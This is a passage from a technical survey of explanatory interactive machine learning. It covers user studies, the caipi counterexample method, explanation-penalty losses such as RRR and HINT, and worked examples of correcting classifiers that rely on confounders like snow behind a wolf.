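This argument also doesn't fully support XIML. It shows at most that people need some way to correct a model, such as a button for changing a wrong label. The case for XIML also depends on whether responding to the explanation works better. An example from Kulesza and colleagues in 2015 makes this plausible. Alice wants emails from her colleague Bob to go into her sports folder if they mention hockey. If she can only move a message there, she has to hope that the program learns from the topic and not from Bob's name. Editing the program's list of words would let her add "hockey" herself.

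### An experiment with and without feedback

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested parts of this argument in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), using two experiments, each with 180 people recruited online. Participants imagined they had to sort their boss's email and reviewed 20 predictions by a naive Bayes classifier that classified emails as being about hockey or baseball.

Half of the participants saw an explanation, which highlighted the three most influential words in the message. Within each half, a third could not give feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words that should matter. This made six groups of about 30 people each. Afterwards, the participants rated statements on a seven-point scale.

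The classifier in the first experiment was poor. It had learned from only 16 emails, scored 76.5% on the test set, and got five of the 20 messages wrong. The table shows how many people agreed that they would feel frustrated if they used it.

| | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Participants were most frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, as the argument would predict. Explanations and a lack of feedback each raised frustration, but Smith-Renner and colleagues found no significant interaction between them, which weakens the support for the argument. Being unable to give feedback was about as frustrating for people who had seen no explanation as for people who had. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the quality of the classifier, not their inability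 to fix it. Trust followed the same pattern, falling with explanations and rising with feedback.

Explanations also did not make people more eager to correct the classifier. Participants rated the importance of being able to give feedback at 6.4 out of 7 on average, with no significant difference between groups. However, ratings that high left little room for explanations to raise them.

The second experiment used a much better classifier, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate. Neither explanation nor feedback made a significant difference to frustration, presumably because the classifier made few mistakes. Trust depended on the combination of the two, but only one difference between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither gave feedback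 nor saw an explanation. This suggests that feedback also needs explanation, since a request for detailed corrections may seem odd to someone who can't see what the model is doing.

The researchers never applied any feedback during the sessions. They told participants it would take effect after the 20 emails, then asked for ratings without showing any new predictions. So the experiments measured how people feel about having a way to correct a model when they haven't seen a correction work.

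After the first experiment, the researchers applied the feedback. Labels raised the poor classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. This supports the idea that ordinary users can repair a model and that they can do more with words than with labels. However, seeing an explanation made almost no difference, with a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points. The task may be too easy to show whether explanations help, because anyone can list hockey words without knowing which ones the classifier uses. In contrast, few people would think to mention the snow behind a wolf unless an explanation had shown that the classifier was relying on it.

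In the first experiment, 53% of the 60 people who could give no feedback predicted that the classifier would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. Many assumed that such programs improve with use. Smith-Renner and colleagues had suspected that explanations would encourage this belief by making the classifier seem able to reflect on its mistakes, but they found no such effect.

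### When people need an explanation and no correction

The argument applies to people who will keep using a model or who are responsible for what it does. Other people need explanations for purposes that correcting the model wouldn't serve and would sometimes undermine.

An auditor has to establish how a system behaved when it made certain decisions. According to Labarta and colleagues, this means reconstructing which model, data and settings produced a given explanation. They note that the EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. An auditor who corrected the model along the way would no longer be examining the system that made the decisions, and would be checking their own work at the next audit.

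Contesting a decision is also different from correcting a model. A rejected loan applicant who learns that her age counted against her wants the lender to reconsider her application. Retraining the model might help later applicants, but it doesn't by itself overturn her rejection. The lender also has good reason not to let applicants adjust the model, since each has an interest in the result.

People also use explanations to learn about a subject. This is the largest group in Chromik and Butz's table, with 17 publications. In one, Das and colleagues gave chess players feedback on the moves they intended to make. Highlighting on the board together with a written explanation improved their play over several days, while highlighting alone did not. A player who "corrected" the program whenever its feedback differed from their own judgment would learn nothing from it. This problem is harder for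 scientists who search a model for patterns that nobody has noticed before. A surprising pattern may be a confounder that they should correct, but if it is a discovery, correcting it would erase what they were looking for.

Even where correcting a model makes sense, it may not be appropriate for every user to do so. Raees and colleagues found only four healthcare studies among their 54, and they cite work with pathologists by Cai and colleagues to support the concern that users' subjective judgements could bias a model they are free to adapt. Labarta and colleagues propose giving developers full access to a model and end users a selected set of explanations, and logging what each user does. Such records are more necessary in XIML because every correction produces a new version of the model, and anyone reviewing a past decision will need the version that made it.

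## The basic loop, and teaching by altered examples

Most XIL methods change a model by repeating a cycle of four steps, which Friedrich and colleagues call the Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise modules. The cycle starts with a model and a pool of examples. The model has been trained on examples annotated with both a label and a person's view of what should matter, while the examples in the pool lack one or both. The table shows what happens to one photograph in a single round.

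| Module | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The current model and the pool | A photograph of a wolf in snow |
| Explain | The model, the photograph and the prediction "wolf" | A heat map that highlights the snow |
| Obtain | The photograph, the prediction and the heat map | The person's label, and a correction that the training procedure can use |
| Revise | The annotated examples, now including this one | A retrained model |

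The Obtain step records a person's feedback and converts it into a form the training procedure can use. When the person marks regions of a heat map, the step turns those marks into either a mask for an explanation penalty or new training examples.

Friedrich and colleagues criticise existing methods for always running the modules in this fixed order. The person sees one explanation and gives one response, so someone who can't tell whether a heat map highlights the snow or the wolf's paws has to answer anyway. Friedrich and colleagues suggest letting the system and the person go back and forth between Explain and Obtain before the model changes.

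### Caipi, step by step

Caipi was the first XIL method. Teso and Kersting named it after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME for its explanations. It takes a labelled set $L$, an unlabelled pool $U$ and a budget of $T$ rounds, and runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier $f$ on $L$.
2. Choose an informative example $x$ from $U$.
3. Predict its label, $\hat{y} = f(x)$.
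4. Compute an explanation $\hat{z}$ of that prediction.
5. Show $x$, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{z}$ to the user.
6. Obtain the correct label $y$ and an explanation correction $C$.
7. Convert $C$ into counterexamples, which are altered copies of $x$.
8. Add $x$, with its label $y$, and the counterexamples to $L$.
9. Remove $x$ from $U$, along with any counterexample that happens to be there.
10. Retrain $f$ on the enlarged $L$.

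Steps 2 to 10 repeat until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough. If steps 4 and 7 were removed and step 6 obtained only a label, this would be ordinary active learning, except that the user would also see the prediction.

The explanations cause two practical problems. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the parts it picked out most often. Early explanations can also be very poor, because the classifier has learned so little. In the 2018 version of their paper, they warn that such explanations may draw the user's attention to irrelevant details, and suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds. But hiding a poor explanation also removes a chance to collect an informative correction.

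### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong reasons

What the user has to do in step 6 depends on the prediction and the explanation. Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases:

- **Right for the right reasons:** the prediction and the explanation are both correct, so the user has nothing to correct.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons:** the prediction is wrong, and the user supplies the correct label. Caipi doesn't ask for a correction to the explanation.
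- **Right for the wrong reasons:** the prediction is correct, but the explanation highlights something irrelevant. The user marks the irrelevant parts.

Active learning already covers two of the three cases, because they require only a label from the user. When a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the label is already correct, so the user has to correct the explanation.

The pseudo-code doesn't show these differences, since every round has the same steps. *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025) counts this among caipi's limitations and rewrites the algorithm with a separate branch for each case. The new version computes an explanation only when the prediction is correct. This avoids many slow runs of LIME, but the user no longer sees why the classifier got something wrong.

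The list also leaves out a fourth combination, a wrong answer based on relevant features. Teso and Kersting exclude it by stating that the explanation of a wrong prediction is "necessarily wrong", and Slany makes the same assumption. But this isn't true of the explanations that users check in caipi. An attribution shows which parts of the input the classifier used, not whether it used them well. Suppose a classifier uses only a husky's muzzle and ears and labels the dog a wolf because the two animals look alike. The heat map highlights features the user considers relevant, so the user has nothing to mark as irrelevant.

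The assumption is easier to defend if the user can also point out that a part counted in the wrong direction. For example, the user could object that the muzzle should have been evidence for "husky". Teso and Kersting allow for such corrections, but in their experiments the corrections only identify irrelevant parts.

This gap probably does little harm when the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because the husky looks like one, since the correct label is the right response. It does more harm when the classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow. The heat map then shows the user the confounder, but caipi collects only the label.

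### From a correction to counterexamples

LIME gives each part $j$ of the input a weight $w_j$. A correction is the set of parts that have some weight in the explanation but that the user considers irrelevant:

$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the user considers part } j \text{ irrelevant} \,\}.$$

A confounder that LIME misses can therefore never enter $C$, however obvious it is to the user.

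For every part in $C$, the set of parts the user marked, caipi makes $c$ copies of the example, changes that part in each copy, and keeps the label. The designers choose $c$. This gives $c|C|$ new examples. With three marked patches of snow and $c = 5$, the training set gains 15 altered photographs of the wolf in addition to the original. They are counterexamples to the rule "snow means wolf", since each shows a wolf with some of the snow missing.

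Teso and Kersting list three ways to change a part: fill it with random values, replace it with some alternative, or borrow the same part from another training example of the same class. Borrowing fails when the confounder appears in every example of the class. If every wolf in the training data has snow behind it, borrowing another wolf's background only replaces snow with snow. A later paper, *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023), summarizes caipi without the same-class restriction. A wolf could then borrow the grass from behind a husky, which would solve the problem.

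The total of $c|C|$ assumes that each copy changes only one marked part. But then each of the 15 wolves still has snow in two of its three patches, and the classifier can still use it. In Teso and Kersting's own illustration, a sudoku grid, all the marked cells change in every copy, and Friedrich and colleagues treat marked pixels the same way. Changing all the marked parts at once requires only $c$ copies and seems better for a confounder that covers several parts.

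Either way, the training set grows with every correction. In 2018, Teso and Kersting suggested that adding only the counterexamples that influence the current model may be more efficient, but left this for future work.

### A worked example

A made-up example with two features shows how a counterexample changes a classifier. Feature 1 is the animal's shape, with 1 for wolf-like and −1 for husky-like. Feature 2 is the background, with 1 for snow and −1 for grass. The training data contain a wolf on snow, $(1, 1)$ with label $+1$, and a husky on grass, $(-1, -1)$ with label $-1$.

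The classifier is a support vector machine, which computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and predicts "wolf" if the score is positive. Training finds the smallest weights that give every wolf a score of at least 1 and every husky a score of at most −1. This keeps the widest possible margin between the two classes. Formally, it minimises $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ subject to

$$w_1 + w_2 + b \ge 1 \;\text{ (wolf on snow)}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 - b \ge 1 \;\text{ (husky on grass)}.$$

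Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are $(0.5, 0.5)$, with $b = 0$. Shape and background get equal weight because nothing in the data distinguishes them. A wolf on grass, $(1, -1)$, scores 0, which is on the boundary between the two classes.

Now a user sees the prediction for the wolf on snow and marks the background as irrelevant. Caipi changes the snow to grass, keeps the label, and adds $(1, -1)$ with label $+1$ to the training data. This creates a third condition, $w_1 - w_2 + b \ge 1$. Adding it to the husky's condition gives $2w_1 \ge 2$, so $w_1$ must be at least 1. The smallest weights are now $(1, 0)$, again with $b = 0$, so the background no longer affects the score. The wolf on grass and a husky on snow both scored 0 before. The wolf now scores 1 and the husky −1, although the training data contains no husky on snow.

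The result also depends on the replacement value. If caipi greyed out the background, setting feature 2 to 0, the new example would be $(1, 0)$. Training would then give weights of $(0.8, 0.4)$ with $b = 0.2$, so the background would still have half as much weight as the shape.

| | No counterexample | Snow changed to grass | Snow greyed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (shape, background) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) |
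| Score of a wolf on grass | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Score of a husky on snow | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

A mistaken correction has just as much effect. If the user marked the shape instead, caipi would add $(-1, 1)$ with label $+1$, the weights would become $(0, 1)$, and the classifier would rely on the snow alone.

Teso and Kersting give a general version of this argument. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of the original example, and let $\delta_\ell = \phi(\bar{x}_\ell) - \phi(x)$ be the change that produced counterexample $\bar{x}_\ell$. Suppose two counterexamples both lie exactly on the margin, so that they have the same score. Then

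$$\langle w, \delta_\ell - \delta_{\ell'} \rangle = 0,$$

which means that the weights are orthogonal (at right angles) to the difference between the two changes. Moving an example in that direction doesn't alter its score. In the constructed case, the original wolf and its altered copy are the pair on the margin. Both score 1, and they differ by $(0, 2)$, so $2w_2 = 0$. The greyed-out copy works less well because the original wolf then scores 1.4 and is no longer on the margin.

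One could also impose the orthogonality directly as a constraint during training. Counterexamples only approximate that constraint, but they can be used with any classifier because they don't change the training procedure. The argument covers only linear classifiers whose training examples can be separated without error, so for a deep network it is an intuition rather than a guarantee.

Slany formally analyzed how counterexamples affect random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. He found that counterexamples make the boundary between the classes more likely to move, but the move doesn't always improve the predictions. He therefore proposes a filter that generates no counterexamples for outliers, which are examples unlike the rest of the data. In a simulation, the filter distinguished helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

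### What the method needs

The irrelevant part has to be separable from the rest of the input. Snow behind a wolf occupies its own region of the photograph, as do the known confounders in the image datasets that Friedrich and colleagues chose. If one hospital's scanner tints the whole picture, there is no separate region to mark.

The alteration must also not change the true label. A wolf pictured on grass is still a wolf, but removing "not" from a film review can turn a negative review into a positive one, and the altered copy would then have the wrong label.

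The user also has to mark the whole confounder. When Friedrich and colleagues simulated users who marked only half of a confounding square, counterexamples helped much less than when they marked all of it. Every original image stays in the training data with its full square, and the added copies still contain the unmarked half.

Finally, the classifier must be able to learn the right rule. Teso and Kersting tested this with a "colours" problem that Ross and colleagues had designed. Each image is a 5 by 5 grid of pixels in four possible colours. An image is positive if its four corners have the same colour (rule 0) or if the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours (rule 1). The dataset contains only images where both rules hold or neither does, so no number of labels can show which rule the classifier should use.

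The researchers chose each rule in turn as the one to teach. A program simulated the user by marking every pixel that LIME had wrongly identified as relevant, and caipi recoloured those pixels. Suppose the target is rule 1 and the classifier relies on the corners. Recolouring a corner of a positive image produces a new image that satisfies only rule 1 and keeps the positive label. Like the wolf on grass, this image distinguishes two rules that the original data could not distinguish.

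Teso and Kersting ran this on two support vector machines. Each feature compared two pixels ("pixel 3 has the same colour as pixel 7"), so 25 pixels gave 300 features. Each rule needs only a few of them. An L2 machine penalises the sum of the squared weights, as in the constructed example, and tends to spread weight over many features. An L1 machine penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so favours rules with few features.

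Corrections clearly steered the L1 machine. Without them, it tended to learn rule 1, which needs fewer features. Corrections towards rule 0 shifted it to that rule, and corrections towards rule 1 made it learn rule 1 faster. Corrections had little effect on the L2 machine, which continued to learn a mixture of the rules.

Teso and Kersting conclude that feedback works as long as the model can capture the right concept clearly. "Clearly" matters because the L2 machine can in principle represent either rule, but a mixture of the two also fits, so training need not settle on one. The form of the explanation may have made this worse, since LIME showed only three or four pixels at a time and each correction could reach only a small share of the weight that the L2 machine had spread over its features. In the constructed example, an L2 machine learned the right rule from a single counterexample,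 but it had only one irrelevant feature to unlearn.

### Caipi in use

*CAIPI in Practice* (Slany, Ott and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method for doctors with no training in machine learning. The interface shows a scan and its predicted category, and a button displays LIME's explanation. The user says whether the prediction is right and, if so, whether the reasons are too. If not, the user marks the correct region and can check the result before confirming it.

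They changed the algorithm in two ways. Users now also correct the explanation when the prediction is wrong, so caipi can learn from the husky that it mislabels because of the snow. Users also mark the relevant region instead of the irrelevant ones. The software cuts it out, then scales, rotates and moves it within an otherwise empty frame. This removes everything irrelevant at once, including confounders that nobody has noticed.

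In their experiments, a small network learned to tell chest CT scans from abdominal ones. It started with 100 labelled scans and received one more in each of 100 rounds. Whenever the user corrected an explanation, it also received zero, one, three or five counterexamples. The table gives the best accuracy it reached.

| Explanations corrected after | No counterexamples | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
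| Right predictions only | 96.0% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Right and wrong predictions | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 97.5% |

Slany and colleagues found no clear benefit from more counterexamples or from correcting explanations after wrong predictions. They got the same result on a second task, telling pullovers from T-shirts. The explanations didn't improve consistently either.

These results don't contradict Teso and Kersting's, because the tasks were so different. Teso and Kersting had added a confounder to their clothing images, and a single counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Slany and colleagues added no confounder, and ordinary active learning already did so well that there was little room for improvement. They also suspect that their alterations contributed to their results, because the counterexamples place the relevant region anywhere in the frame, while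 the test images are roughly centred.

The same network trained on 14,000 scans reached 94.7%, while caipi needed only 200 different scans. Explanation corrections can't be the reason caipi needed fewer, because the version without counterexamples also needed only 200. Slany and colleagues nevertheless take the comparison as clear evidence in caipi's favour.

Slany later developed several variants. One uses a generative model to produce more plausible images than cutting and moving can. Another, FairCaipi, works on tables of personal data. The user objects when an explanation shows that a protected attribute such as sex influenced a prediction, and FairCaipi then generates counterexamples with that attribute randomised. He reports that FairCaipi outperformed an established method for reducing bias.

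He also describes a weakness he calls catastrophic feedback forgetting. A few counterexamples may carry too little weight among the other training data for the retrained model to reflect what the user said. Designers could give counterexamples extra weight, as EluciDebug does with corrections, but Teso and Kersting recommend giving counterexamples less weight when users are likely to make mistakes.

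## Correcting a model by penalising its explanations

Counterexamples change the training data and leave the training procedure alone. An explanation penalty keeps the data and changes what training minimises. Friedrich and colleagues write the general objective as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(X), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X).$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how far the model's outputs $f_\theta(X)$ are from the labels $y$, as in ordinary training. The explanation loss $L_{\text{exp}}$ compares the model's explanation, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, with the person's feedback, $\text{expl}_X$, which is usually a mask over the input. $\lambda$ is the weight given to the explanation loss relative to the prediction loss.

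The model's explanation depends on its parameters $\theta$, so training can lower the explanation loss by changing the model. But the explanation must be recomputed at every training step, and LIME is too slow for that to be practical. When Ross and colleagues roughly timed both methods on a laptop, explaining one handwritten digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with input gradients. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and three seconds with input gradients.

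### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues' loss, usually abbreviated RRR, covers $N$ examples with $D$ features each and $K$ categories:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The "right answers" term is the usual prediction loss,

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk},$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct category for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The term grows when the correct category gets a low probability. The last term of the loss is a standard one that keeps the parameters small.

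The "right reasons" term, $\lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}}$, is the explanation penalty, with

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} (A_{nd}\, g_{nd})^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}.$$

The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add nothing to the penalty. The factor $g_{nd}$ is the input gradient of the sum of the log probabilities, rather than of one category's score. Squaring it treats positive and negative gradients alike and penalises one large gradient more than several small ones with the same total magnitude. Each example has its own mask, so a corner can be marked irrelevant in one picture but not in another.

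The sum of log probabilities looks odd, but it helps with a weakness of plain input gradients, which almost vanish when the model is very sure of its answer. Suppose there are two categories, and the model computes the probability of "wolf", $p$, from a score $s$ using the standard logistic formula. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

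At $p = 0.99$, the plain gradient is 1% of the score's slope, while the summed version is 98% of it in size, so the loss still penalises a confident prediction based on snow. But the summed version is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the loss doesn't penalise a completely undecided prediction. Ross and colleagues chose log probabilities because they worked best in practice, and found that summing over the categories gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted one.

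Developers normally choose settings like $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on held-back data, but if those data contain the same confounder, this method favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger $\lambda_1$ the penalty outweighed the labels and the model did no better than guessing. They used 1,000 for most of their experiments. With the grey squares masked, their digit classifier did as well as the same network trained and tested on ordinary digits.

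### Two features, then three

We can illustrate the penalty with the previous section's two training examples: a wolf on snow, $(1, 1)$, labelled $+1$, and a husky on grass, $(-1, -1)$, labelled $-1$. This time the model is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained with squared error. Both examples give the same error, $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, changes both weights equally, so weights that start at zero reach $(0.5, 0.5)$.

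Now a user marks the background as irrelevant in both pictures. The gradient of the score with respect to the background is simply $w_2$, so the loss per example becomes

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda w_2^2.$$

This is zero only at $(1, 0)$, so any positive $\lambda$ leads there. With a small $\lambda$, the weights first come close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and then move slowly towards $(1, 0)$, so stopping early would leave some weight on the snow. Changing the snow to grass in a counterexample gave the same weights, but the penalty doesn't require anyone to choose a replacement for the snow.

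The size of $\lambda$ matters more once the loss also keeps the weights small. Adding $\beta(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ gives a solution with

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \lambda}.$$

If $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are equal, the snow keeps half as much weight as the shape.

Suppose there is another confounder that nobody has marked. Every husky in the training data wears a collar and no wolf does, so feature 3 is 1 for no collar and −1 for a collar. The examples become $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1, -1)$. Without a penalty, each feature has a weight of one third. Penalising the snow splits its weight equally between the shape and the collar.

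| | No penalty | Penalty on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (shape, background, collar) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Score of a husky on snow with a collar | −0.33 | −1 |
| Score of a husky on grass without a collar | −0.33 | 0 |

The correction has replaced one wrong reason with another. The model now does better on a husky in the snow, but it can no longer correctly classify a husky without a collar.

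Friedrich and colleagues penalised a skin cancer classifier for using the coloured patches beside some lesions. The corrected model's heat maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, a confounder the researchers hadn't known about. The heat maps don't show whether the penalty made the model rely more on the corners or only revealed that it was already using them.

This is a good reason to collect masks interactively. A user who sees the next explanation can mark the collar too, which moves the weights to $(1, 0, 0)$. Someone who drew all the masks before training would have had to anticipate the collar.

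Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure for when nobody can supply a mask. It trains a model, automatically masks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model with those features penalised, and repeats. An expert then looks at the explanations and picks a model. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but some later models used the squares again.

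### Penalising other explanations

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be hard to read and the masks hard to specify, because a single pixel means little to a person. Later methods keep the general objective but change the type of explanation or what the mask represents.

| Method | Explanation used in the loss | What the person marks |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradients | Irrelevant parts |
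| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | Irrelevant parts |
| RBR | Influence functions | Irrelevant parts |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Irrelevant parts |
| HINT | Grad-CAM | Relevant parts |

**RRR-G.** Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty from the input to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM takes its gradients. If $h_{nd}$ is a value in that layer, the "right reasons" term becomes

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_{k} c_k\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2,$$

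where $c_k$ compensates for categories with few examples. The mask now covers a coarse grid instead of single pixels. Each cell of that grid draws on a wide area of the picture, so information about the snow could still reach the decision through a cell centred on the wolf. This might be why the correction was incomplete on Schramowski and colleagues' colour photographs of plant leaves, where they could not fully remove the model's reliance on the background.

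**RBR** ("right for the better reasons"), by Shao and colleagues (2021), penalises influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a training example were slightly different. The calculation uses second derivatives. Friedrich and colleagues found that it needed a lot of computing power and made training slow and unstable, so they had to cap the loss.

**CDEP** (contextual decomposition explanation penalisation), by Rieger and colleagues (2020), treats the marked region as a unit. Contextual decomposition splits the output of each layer into a part that comes from the region and a part that comes from the rest of the picture. It follows both parts through to the final score. If $r_\theta(x_n)$ is the region's contribution and $t_n$ is the contribution it should have, the explanation loss is

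$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n \lVert r_\theta(x_n) - t_n \rVert_1,$$

which adds up the absolute differences. For a confounder, $t_n$ is zero. Friedrich and colleagues print the person's mask in place of $t_n$. Taken literally, with 1 marking irrelevant parts, their formula would encourage the model to use the snow.

**HINT** (human importance-aware network tuning), by Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), asks what the model should use. In Friedrich and colleagues' version, the mask $M_n$ is 1 on the relevant parts, and the loss is the squared distance between mask and heat map:

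$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\bigl(\text{expl}_\theta(X_n) - M_n\bigr)^2.$$

### Naming wrong reasons and right ones

People usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than the right one. Friedrich and colleagues point out that the relevant part of a picture tends to be much smaller than the irrelevant part. Sometimes nobody knows the right reason. For example, Schramowski and colleagues' plant data include infected leaves with no visible symptoms. Even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation for those would look like, but can say with confidence that the gel under the leaf is irrelevant.

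Penalties also avoid a technical problem. Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on relevant features but decided against it, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. In the three-feature example, suppose a reward pushes the weight on the animal's shape towards a target $t$, by adding $\lambda(w_1 - t)^2$ to the loss, and does not target the other weights. With $t = 1$, training finds the ideal weights, $(1, 0, 0)$. With $t = 0.5$, it finds $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, so the confounders still supply half the total. With $t = 2$, it finds $(2, -0.5, -0.5)$, and snow now counts as evidence against a wolf. All three solutions fit the training data perfectly.

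A penalty avoids this problem because the target for an irrelevant feature is always zero. However, the penalised model may not move to the right reason, as the collar showed. A model rewarded for using the right reason may still use the wrong one as well.

HINT's squared loss should offer some protection, since the mask is 0 outside the relevant region and any attribution there adds to the loss. But in Friedrich and colleagues' test on clothing images with grey squares, HINT left the classifier as badly misled as before. They suspect that rewards are too weak to overcome a confounder, but that doesn't fit easily with a formula that also penalises attribution to the squares. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may be part of the problem, because RRR-G also did worse than RRR on these images. The original HINT is less strict. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues,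 2023) describes it as penalising differences between people's and the model's rankings of regions by importance. Weights of $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ would satisfy a ranking that puts the animal's shape first, even though 60% of the total is on confounders.

Rewards also cause problems when masks are rough. Annotators of medical images often draw a box around an abnormality, and the box can include healthy tissue. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which trains on Grad-CAM maps of such images, warns that requiring the explanation to fill the box would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue. Its loss compares each abnormality's map only with the boxes for that abnormality, and skips images that have no such box.

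*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines both approaches by rewarding attribution inside the relevant regions and penalising attribution outside them. A further term keeps the model's classifications stable while its explanations change, using the category the model predicts rather than the true label. This does no harm when a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, but it also preserves incorrect predictions.

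### Penalties compared with counterexamples

Counterexamples work with any classifier that can be retrained, but penalties need a differentiable model and someone who can change its training objective. The Grad-CAM versions only work on convolutional networks. A company that rents a classifier from a supplier may be able to add training data but probably can't change the loss.

In return, penalties take less storage. Where caipi added 15 altered photographs of one wolf, a penalty needs only one mask.

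Counterexamples and explanation penalties add computation in different places. Counterexamples enlarge the training set, so each pass through it takes longer, and caipi also has to run LIME for every query. A penalty adds no examples, but training has to differentiate the explanation itself, which adds work for every masked example at every step. This work is manageable for input gradients but can be prohibitive for influence functions.

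Penalties also seem to need fewer corrections than counterexamples. In Friedrich and colleagues' simulations, RRR overcame the grey squares with a few dozen masks, while counterexamples required considerably more. One likely reason is that developers can increase $\lambda$ to strengthen a few masks, whereas a few counterexamples can have little effect among thousands of ordinary examples. The number of masks needed also depends on how they are distributed during training. Ross and colleagues needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch a network from one rule to the other in the colours problem. When they included some images with masks in every small training batch, 50 were enough.

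### What happens between the training examples

RRR controls the gradient only at the training examples. Heo and colleagues object that a model can have a gradient of zero at all of them and still depend on the confounder everywhere else.

The two-feature data allow an extreme case. Take the model

$$f(x) = \frac{3x_2 - x_2^3}{2},$$

which ignores the animal completely. It gives exactly $1$ for the wolf on snow and $-1$ for the husky on grass, so the prediction loss is zero. Its slope with respect to the background is $(3 - 3x_2^2)/2$, which is zero at both examples, so the explanation penalty is zero too. Yet it calls every animal on snow a wolf. The weighted sum in the earlier example couldn't do this because its slope is the same everywhere, but a neural network can bend between the training points.

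Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness is easy to control. Even with the gradient fixed at zero at every training point, changing the irrelevant feature can still change the output, unless the model is very smooth. They saw the same effect in a small neural network trained on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. The boundary between the categories was vertical at each training point, as the penalty required, but curved in between. Strongly penalising large weights straightened it.

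Smoothing weakens the model's response to relevant features as well as irrelevant ones. On a harder version of the digit task, in which a coloured patch fills half of each picture, RRR shrank the gradients on both the patch and the digit. The patch's gradients became tiny, but they were still typically about a quarter the size of the digit's.

Heo and colleagues' remedy is to change the irrelevant part during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer:

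$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\bigl(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $m$ is the mask, which is 1 on irrelevant features. Adding $\epsilon \odot m$ changes only those features, each by at most $\kappa$. The maximum is over these changes, so it corresponds to the most damaging one, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. This resembles teaching by counterexamples, except that new alterations are computed as the model changes during training.

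In the constructed case, a small $\kappa$ would hardly reveal the fault, because moving the wolf's background from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score only from 1 to about 0.99. With $\kappa = 2$, the background can change all the way to grass, and the score falls to −1.

Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. One averages over random changes, another follows gradients to search for a damaging change, and the third uses the range of values each layer can produce to calculate an upper bound on the damage. The gradient search is slow, and the bound works well only for small networks.

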